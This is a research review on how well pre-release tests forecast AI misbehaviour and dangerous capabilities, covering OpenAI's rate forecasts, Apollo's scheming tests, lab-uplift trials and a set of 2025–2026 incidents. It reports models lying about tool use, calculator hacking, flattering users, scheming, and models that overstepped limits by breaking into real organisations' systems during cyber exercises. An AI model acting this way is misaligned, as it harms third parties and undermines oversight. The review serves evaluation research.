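| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Both |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Both |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Simulation |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Previous rate |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Previous rate |

The five exceptions for the previous rate are the categories in which misbehaviour more than doubled, which somebody deciding on a release would most want to know about. Simulation gave a clear warning of one, correctly forecasting that lying about tools would triple. It also forecast too small a rise in hateful content and a slight rise in extremism. For emotional reliance and calculator hacking, it forecast rates below the old ones, so a developer who trusted it would have expected an improvement.

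Simulation caught lying about tools and came closer than the old rate on hate, but it was badly wrong on two categories where the old rate would have been an adequate forecast. Claims of real-world experiences, such as having visited a restaurant, fell by much less than simulation had forecast.

The tie is too little evidence to call the methods equally good, because they differ in only four categories, two in each direction. The count also ignores forecasts that were too high. The previous rate was more than double the real one for evaluation awareness and for confirmation hacking, where the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. Simulation never overestimated by that much. Counting errors in both directions, simulation was off by more than a factor of two in five categories and the previous rate in seven. The result also depends on the limit used. At 1.5 times the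 forecast, simulation has nine exceptions and the previous rate has six or seven, depending on rounding. At three times the forecast, they have three each.

Five rates were more than twice their forecasts, though OpenAI had not claimed 95% confidence that each would stay within that limit. If it had, it should have expected one exception among the 20 categories, and five would put it in the amber zone, one short of red. An accurate forecaster would have five or more exceptions only about 0.3% of the time if the categories were independent, but about 8% of the time if their outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the illustrative figure used earlier. The five exceptions suggest that a developer using this version of simulation should set its limits well above twice the forecast.

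Challenging Prompts were a worse guide to how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave than either simulation or the previous rate, which requires no new measurement. In the nine categories they cover, the converted scores have four exceptions, the previous rate has two and simulation has one. Two of the four exceptions, sexual content and hate, were only just over the limit. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, which translated into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The test is meant to inform launch decisions, but OpenAI never presented its scores as forecasts of real rates and warns against reading them that way in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

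### Three versions of the forecast

The results above come from the third version of the analysis. Williams and colleagues say they registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, on the Open Science Framework, a public archive where researchers can record predictions and methods before seeing results. But the measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after release, which implies a release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the discrepancy. Either way, none of the conversations they later measured had happened yet.

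After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts with the same categories, measurement window and statistical tests. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, and then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts.

| Version | Better than the previous rate? | Better than Challenging Prompts? |
|---|---|---|
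| 6 March, registered first | No (p = 0.64) | Not significantly (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, revised before seeing outcomes | Not significantly (p = 0.20) | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | No (p = 0.66) | Yes, but not a confirmatory result (p = 0.047) |

The March forecasts are the only ones that OpenAI could have used when it decided to release GPT-5.4, and they beat neither rival significantly.

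One mistake was a copying error, in which the researchers recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322, so the error made the previous-rate forecast look much less accurate than it was. Correcting it accounts for essentially all of the score's change from 0.20 to 0.66. The other mistake was in the code that converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates, and fixing it improved that rival forecast.

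These p-values are also coarse. The test calculates how often a difference this large would appear if the sign of each category's difference were random, and nine categories allow only 512 combinations of signs. A p-value of 0.006 means that 3 of the 512 combinations were at least as favourable to simulation as the observed result, and 0.047 means that 24 were.

Both corrections weakened OpenAI's case. The researchers published all three sets of results, which is good practice because nobody outside the company would otherwise know how much the conclusion depended on the version.

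The April forecasts were blind, so the researchers could not have fitted them to the answers. GPT-5.4 had been in public use for more than six weeks by then, and people at OpenAI may have formed some impression of how it behaved, but this probably made little difference to an automated pipeline. The larger problem is that OpenAI didn't yet have this method when it released GPT-5.4, so the forecasts show only how well it could have predicted the model's behaviour if it had. The first fair test of the new pipeline would be the next model.

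Williams and colleagues think that their simulation has a fixed bias, which would distort the forecasts for old and new models alike. A developer could try to cancel this bias by multiplying the old model's real rate by the proportional change in the simulated rate. For harassment, the simulated rate went from 37.6 to 36.5, so the adjusted forecast would be 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. In the nine categories with published figures, the adjustment would have reduced the typical error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4. Like any improvement suggested now, though, it benefits from hindsight, and it counts for very little until someone registers it before a release and it works.

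The copying error also shows that a developer has to freeze more than its forecasts. The registered document contained the wrong baseline, and nobody noticed until after the researchers had seen the outcomes. An outside body that held the data and code and ran the scoring might have found the error earlier, and others would not have to take the developer's word that its corrections were neutral.

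### What OpenAI published at the time

OpenAI published some forecasts when it released the model. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a pilot based on the company's December 2025 research on what it called production evaluations. According to the card, that research could predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become very significantly more common. The research had also reported that GPT-5.1 was calculator hacking and asking for unnecessary confirmations.

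The card gives forecasts for the 11 kinds of forbidden content. Its harassment forecast, for example, was that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would not violate the policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The real rate in the later study was 63.4. By the same limit of twice the forecast, four of the card's 11 forecasts are exceptions: sexual content, sexual content involving minors, emotional reliance and extremism. The revised April forecasts have two exceptions in the same categories, so the improvements to the simulation seem to have helped.

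The card's forecasts implied that eight of the 11 rates would fall from GPT-5.2's level, but in the study's measurements eight of the 11 rose. This comparison is rough, because the card and the study give different rates even for GPT-5.2 (59.5 and 88.7 per 100,000 for sexual content), which suggests that OpenAI changed something in its sampling or grading. The card also said real rates should be lower than its estimates, which left out ChatGPT's other safeguards, but ten of the 11 measured rates were higher than estimated.

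The tests failed most clearly to forecast emotional reliance. OpenAI had also tested for it in long conversations with simulated users who tried to provoke bad replies, and GPT-5.4's failure rate in those conversations fell from 4.7% to 1.5%. Both this deliberately difficult test and a representative sample of ordinary conversations pointed to an improvement, but in real use the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000.

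From this evidence, the card concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour, especially of the most concerning kinds. Extremist content became about five times as common and emotional reliance more than doubled, though both remained rare. Unlike the numbers behind it, the card's conclusion can't be scored, because the card didn't define "very significant" or list the most concerning categories.

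### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Outside researchers have no access to private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

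Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The average error was less than a factor of three in most categories. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a decent result for conversations two or three years old, but an outsider relying on it would still pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

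A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports larger errors for what looks like the same test. For misaligned behaviour, the paper gives an average error of 2.5 times when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 times when it couldn't, as would usually be the case for an outsider. The post gives 3.6 and 4.0 times. Sheahan and Carroll explain in a footnote that they included more models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3 for a total of five. Their 19 categories, compared with the paper's 20, include biological risk but leave out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors.

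Sheahan and Carroll also report a figure that is hard to reconcile with their plain average error of a factor of 3.6 across eight misalignment categories. They say raw errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories that seemed most connected to agentic work as in the rest. These six include lying about tools, calculator hacking and claiming to have finished work, and agentic work means using tools to carry out a task in many steps. No error can be smaller than a factor of 1, so the six would have to average at least 37, and the plain average over all eight would be at least 28.

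The two figures must therefore use different kinds of average. A few categories probably hardly ever occurred in WildChat, and their enormous ratios dominate a plain average but count for much less in an average of logarithms. OpenAI's own data shows a similar gap, where Simulation's errors for GPT-5.4 have a plain average of 2.6 but a geometric mean of 1.75, mostly because of calculator hacking. The figure of 37 is best read as a sign that some agentic forecasts failed completely, not as a typical error. The weakness in agentic categories is still real, because they also do significantly worse on a more robust score in the post.

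It makes sense that old chat data would fail there, since about two thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, so ordinary requests can be enough to trigger a model's misbehaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. This compares one test with another, not with behaviour in use, so it isn't a backtest. Newer models tend to do better on both tests, which could account for some of the agreement. The judge was also made by OpenAI, one of the four companies whose models were ranked,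 although replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

### What the sample leaves out

All of the real-world evidence comes from OpenAI, which chose the categories, built the graders and holds the data. It used only conversations from people who allow it to improve its models with their data. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use, its coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Somebody planning a crime might well use a temporary chat or turn off data sharing, so the study's misuse rates could be lower than the true ones.

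According to OpenAI, the method as tested also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Extremism, one of the categories with exceptions, was close to this limit, since a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 rests on two or three cases in a sample of 200,000.

The researchers also registered a forecast that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and their audit of real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for that assumption is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

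The study also does not test dangerous capabilities. A low rate of help with violent wrongdoing is very weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could get GPT-5.4 to do.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept publishing such forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would potentially violate the harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases". The forecast for fabricated facts went up, but OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details was causing false positives, and said it would investigate.

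The same card extends the method to OpenAI's own staff, who use the models as coding agents. A second model simulates the files and online services the agent would use, because an unreleased model acting on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In this test, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, about 0.01% of cases reached level 3 for each model and none reached level 4.

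Checking those forecasts later would depend on OpenAI noticing misbehaviour when it happens, and the card suggests that its monitor could underrate unfamiliar kinds. To test this, OpenAI removed known categories of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3, and human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4. A new and serious problem could therefore go uncounted for some time, which would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

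OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, from July 2026, has separate sections forecasting misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT and in internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many high-severity flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

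OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison of forecast and real rates of misbehaviour for any model after GPT-5.4, and no other developer seems to have published one at all. GPT-5.5 would have been the natural test of the April pipeline, since OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-5.5 before release, using a method it had already revised.

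## Have capability tests predicted what models, or people using them, could later do?

Nobody appears to have published a backtest like OpenAI's for dangerous capabilities. Developers must make several assumptions to forecast from a capability test. Those who use precursor evaluations assume that the simpler ability will appear first. To use a test of this year's model to forecast what next year's can do, they must judge how fast scores will rise. A high score on biology questions is worrying only if people who use the model can then do more in a laboratory. Researchers have checked each of these assumptions, but rarely more than a few times.

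### Do the simpler abilities appear first?

In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built precursor tests for scheming, which means secretly working against developers or users to reach a goal. They tested whether a model could reason about itself and keep track of what other people know, both of which scheming would require. Apollo used these tests for its assessment in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In December 2024 it released tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its goal conflicts with what its developers or users want. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests.

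Apollo ran 22 models through every test 100 times. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model got. In one precursor test, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter blocked. The easy instructions mentioned the filter and gave the location of the list of forbidden words. The hard version gave no hints, so the model had to detect that something was altering its output.

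Apollo first looked for a threshold that could serve as a warning. A useful rule would be that no model averaging below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming. A model that breaks the rule is a miss, which a regulator would record as an exception. Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs had few misses, but often because the rule was almost impossible to break, as with a scheming threshold of 0.85. Many of the more useful pairs had misses.

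Apollo also compared the scores directly. If the precursor abilities are easier than scheming, models should score higher on them. They mostly did in the easy and medium versions, but not in the hard ones. In a linear regression, precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores, though easy precursors predicted easy scheming tests better than hard precursors predicted hard ones.

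One reason is that many models scored zero on the hard precursors, and a zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding. Apollo adds that these tests usually depended on a single unexpected insight, which even very capable models missed. A developer relying on the hard precursors would therefore have tended to underestimate the danger, since a model could fail them and still scheme.

Apollo judged the predictive power of precursors "clearly insufficient for high-stakes scenarios" and advised evaluators to test the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. That is sensible, but a model that passes a direct test already has the ability, so the developer loses the advance notice that precursors were supposed to give.

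A real forecast would probably have done worse. Apollo could compare 300 pairs of thresholds after seeing both sets of scores, whereas a developer in May 2024 would have had to pick one pair before seeing any scheming scores. Precursor scores also need to predict better than a simpler baseline, just as deployment simulation had to beat the previous model's rate. The obvious baseline here is a general intelligence index. The precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with such an index, so general ability accounts for about two thirds of their variation, and much of what they measured was available without running the precursor tests.

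Some of the errors may come from the scheming tests rather than the precursors. Apollo acknowledges that its scheming tests measure propensity as well as capability, so a model that could scheme but didn't would look like a false alarm. The study also only compares tests with other tests on the same 22 models, so it doesn't show whether either set predicts scheming in real use, or how many months of warning a precursor would give.

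### How soon will a model reach a given ability?

Forecasts of when AI will reach a particular score are easier to check. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, written with the help of 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most predicted a date after 2030. By April 2025, months after the survey, the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team.

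This was a large error in the dangerous direction. A developer that planned its safeguards around the forecast would have been at least five years late. The error would count as one exception in a backtest, however many of the 68 participants made it, because they were all forecasting the same event.

This case alone doesn't show that experts always underestimate AI progress. A forecast that something will not happen before 2030 can be proved wrong in 2025 but can't be proved right until 2030, so anyone who scores long-range forecasts early will find the underestimates first. A fair score has to include the forecasts that are still open. The institute asked its experts about thirteen capability scenarios, most of which they expected to come true between 2030 and 2040. When it published the summary, AI had met one and had probably met another, a test of long written answers about biological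 threats. The rest were still open.

Projected trends in cyber ability avoid this problem, because they can prove too fast or too slow within months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resembled the tasks in its collection. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

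The difference matters more the further ahead someone forecasts. Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A developer that set its limit at 1.5 times the value projected from the November trend would have had an exception within a year if the faster trend continued. It would be unfair to count this against UK AISI, which describes the fitted curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction. But developers have to plan for the next model, and extrapolating from past results is the obvious way to start.

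By December 2026 the institute was running out of difficult tests. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a practice network for attackers) that the institute had built. Once models beat the hardest test, evaluators can no longer use it to measure how far the next model has advanced.

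A model's measured ability can also rise after its release without any change to the model. The Naptime project used a better scaffold to raise GPT-4 Turbo's score on one benchmark to 71%. If OpenAI had published a ceiling of, say, 20% on that benchmark, Naptime's result would have counted as an exception. The error would again have been an underestimate of danger, as elicitation errors nearly always are.

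Evaluators sometimes accept this error on purpose. UK AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task so that it can compare results over time, and it says that the limit understates what the strongest models can do. The limit works for measuring a trend, and would also work for a capability ceiling that names the same budget. A developer would be wrong to treat the result as the most that a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker can pay for more tokens.

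### Can novices do more in a laboratory?

These forecasts concern what the model can do, but biological misuse also needs somebody to do the laboratory work. By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026) and written by one of the organisers of a later trial. Those questions did not test whether o3 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

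Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, tested this with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received no protocols or equipment training, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

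Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process for making a virus, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. For safety, the participants produced a virus that can't replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
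| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all the core tasks. The models may still have helped a little, since the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and its members tended to get further through the steps before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

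The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers chose the number of participants based on expected success rates of 19% and 40% on the core tasks. The actual rates were lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It does provide fairly good evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using models from mid-2025.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecasts for the three core tasks, and the ratios calculated from them, were as follows.

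| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

This time the experts overestimated the danger. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of 77 would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' estimate of 16%, it would have been 0.3%.

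This error would not have counted as an exception, because the outcome was better than forecast, but it worsens the Brier score. If each of the 77 participants counts as one event, a forecast of 27% scores 0.097, the superforecasters' 16% scores 0.061, and a forecast equal to the actual rate would have scored 0.049.

The forecasters were less wrong about the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate with only the internet. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues' pooled model puts this ratio at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and all the forecast ratios fall inside that interval. The virologists, whose forecasts of the success rates were furthest off, had an implied ratio of 1.33. The close match is probably a coincidence, and a ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was overestimating how many beginners could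 do this work with only the internet, rather than misjudging how much AI would help.

Forecasters may also have trouble judging what a test score implies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match the top team on the virology test, which it later did. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their own group, after August 2025, the median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who saw the trial's results. The two surveys used different people and slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Still, AI reaching the milestone seems to have alarmed people less than the first group had expected.

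### Why high scores did not become laboratory skill

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The second is that participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

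Many people took the results as evidence that tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice, matters. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and dispute part of this interpretation. In the DNA task they examined, participants had to choose the right fragments from a collection before assembling them, and choosing fragments requires no manual skill.

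Bad advice from the models was evidently a large part of why people in the AI group failed the task, although the original analysis made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. In that analysis, 56 people asked for the correct fragments and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had also asked for incorrect fragments, and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41%. That figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with good advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

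This matters for newer models because a new release can correct wrong advice, whereas a lack of manual skill would remain an obstacle however good the models became. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. A developer that used the 2025 result as a limit for a 2026 model could therefore underestimate the danger, even though the forecasts for 2025 had overestimated it.

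Studies have found larger effects of AI on novices' written work than on their laboratory work. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* discusses a study in which access to language models made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions, raising their accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. UK AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with AI as with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This doesn't contradict Active Site's results, since some novices in its trial also succeeded, with and without AI. But a forecast that laboratory success would increase fivefold, as protocol writing did, would have been well outside the interval from Active Site's trial.

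### Later trials

The largest study with a newer model, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), assessed only written plans. It tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts, who planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some had the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some began without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

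The study measured both the quality of the model's instructions and the improvement in people's plans. Experts rated the instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological, 26% of nuclear and 19% of biological. All four exceeded the 10% threshold the researchers had chosen. But the model improved people's plans enough to count as "material uplift" only for radiological attacks. The chemical and radiological ratings were almost identical, so nobody could have used them to predict that only the radiological plans would improve that much.

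A developer that treated expert-level instructions as a warning of uplift would have had one correct warning, three false alarms and no missed cases. Some of the false alarms may reflect the researchers' demanding standard for uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant and amount to at least a tenth of the scale, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising a plan. In the chemical case, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans, but not enough to meet the standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the results rest on experts' opinions of them. Amazon then added safeguards for the radiological risk and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

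Researchers have started to run similar trials for hacking. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by UK AISI, was designed to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. In the study, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Test scores should be a better guide to real ability in hacking than in biology, because the model can carry out the steps itself. For the same reason, a trial of human attackers measures only part of the risk. The models that beat UK AISI's hardest cyber range could be dangerous even if they did not improve a beginner's skills.

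All of these trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. AI companies launched four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and a four-person team needed more than a year to set it up. In a post for METR, the organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmark tests, which developers would still run on every model. This would work only where a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download. The organiser also warns that trials may understate real-world ability, because people take time to learn how to use a model well and outside developers may need months to build useful tools around it.

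Comparing two models can be quicker. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight working hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A developer could forecast this speed-up for its next model and check the forecast soon after release. One programming task can't substitute for laboratory work, but a biological study could use the same design, with a group using the previous model instead of an internet-only group.

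Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts for a repeat of Active Site's trial. After forecasters saw the first results, their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. A repeat of the same size could reveal only a large error in these forecasts, because even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a group of 77 would usually have between two and ten successes (3% to 13%).

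## Did pre-release testing foresee the serious incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Developers had often seen a milder form of the behaviour behind these incidents but rarely warned how serious it could become. In four of the eight cases below, nobody had made a forecast that the incident could contradict.

A case counts as foreseen if the developer described the behaviour beforehand at about the severity that later occurred, and as foreseen in milder form if the developer described only something similar and less harmful. It counts as missed if the developer tested the model and gave no warning, and as not scorable if there was no relevant forecast before the event.

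| Case | What the developer had reported | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Tests and user trials looked good | The model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew the update | Missed |
| Espionage using Claude, disclosed November 2025 | Scores on hacking tests, but no forecast of misuse | A suspected state-sponsored group attacked organisations with Claude's help | Not scorable |
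| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Nothing yet about this model | It broke into third parties' systems during a test | Not scorable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, found July 2026 | Reckless actions and biased reasoning, with less harm | They attacked real organisations during tests | Foreseen in milder form |
| Anthropic's internal research model, found July 2026 | No system card, because it was not for release | It broke into a company's application, then stopped | Not scorable |
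| Mythos 5 in British government tests, reported August 2026 | The same milder behaviour | It acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs | Foreseen in milder form |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | No system card for the main model | OpenAI's agents broke into another company | Not scorable |
| Claude on real websites, reported October 2026 | An earlier model rarely got around restrictions | Claude got around restrictions, with minimal harm | Foreseen |

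Only the January verdict is largely undisputed. Every case also involves something going wrong, so the set leaves out reassuring tests that proved right and warnings about harms that never happened. Nobody can calculate a success rate without those.

### Flattery and espionage in 2025

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with users far too readily even when they were angry or about to do something rash. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said its automated tests had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

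The verdict of "missed" could be disputed because the testers were uneasy, but they didn't predict what would go wrong or how badly. A test for sycophancy might have helped, though having a category for a problem doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A year later OpenAI was measuring emotional reliance, a related problem, and forecast that the rate would fall with GPT-5.4, but it more than doubled.

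The espionage case is harder to score. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills since February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 40 practice challenges, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A score on those challenges doesn't measure how likely spies are to use the model, so the campaign couldn't contradict it. Counting the campaign as foreseen because fear of such attacks led to the tests would make nearly every misuse of AI foreseen.

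Anthropic also predicted in November that such attacks would keep getting easier. The prediction was right, but it included no number or date, so it would have been hard to get wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which attackers ranging from state services to lone individuals had adopted the same way of working. In one criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

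### Claude models in other people's systems

The main case is a set of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model reached the open internet during a cybersecurity exercise that required it to find a hidden piece of information.

Opus 4.7 failed to find the answer on its practice target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it in four runs. In one run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding that the company was real and stopping.

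The early version of Opus 4.6 had the strongest mitigating circumstances. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness, meaning that a model keeps pursuing its task even when that could do harm, and to biased reasoning, meaning that it interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Anthropic had described both before the incidents. Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' credentials, and Fable 5 had fixed prices in a simulated business, justifying the practice after first calling it unethical. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) warned that Mythos Preview was willing to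 take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

None of this was a warning that a model would spend hours attacking real organisations. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

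Outside testers had mostly measured ability. Before release, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, though it noticed that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had described that earlier model as better at hacking than its predecessors. It was therefore no surprise that Claude could break into a poorly defended company, though it was surprising that it did so during an exercise.

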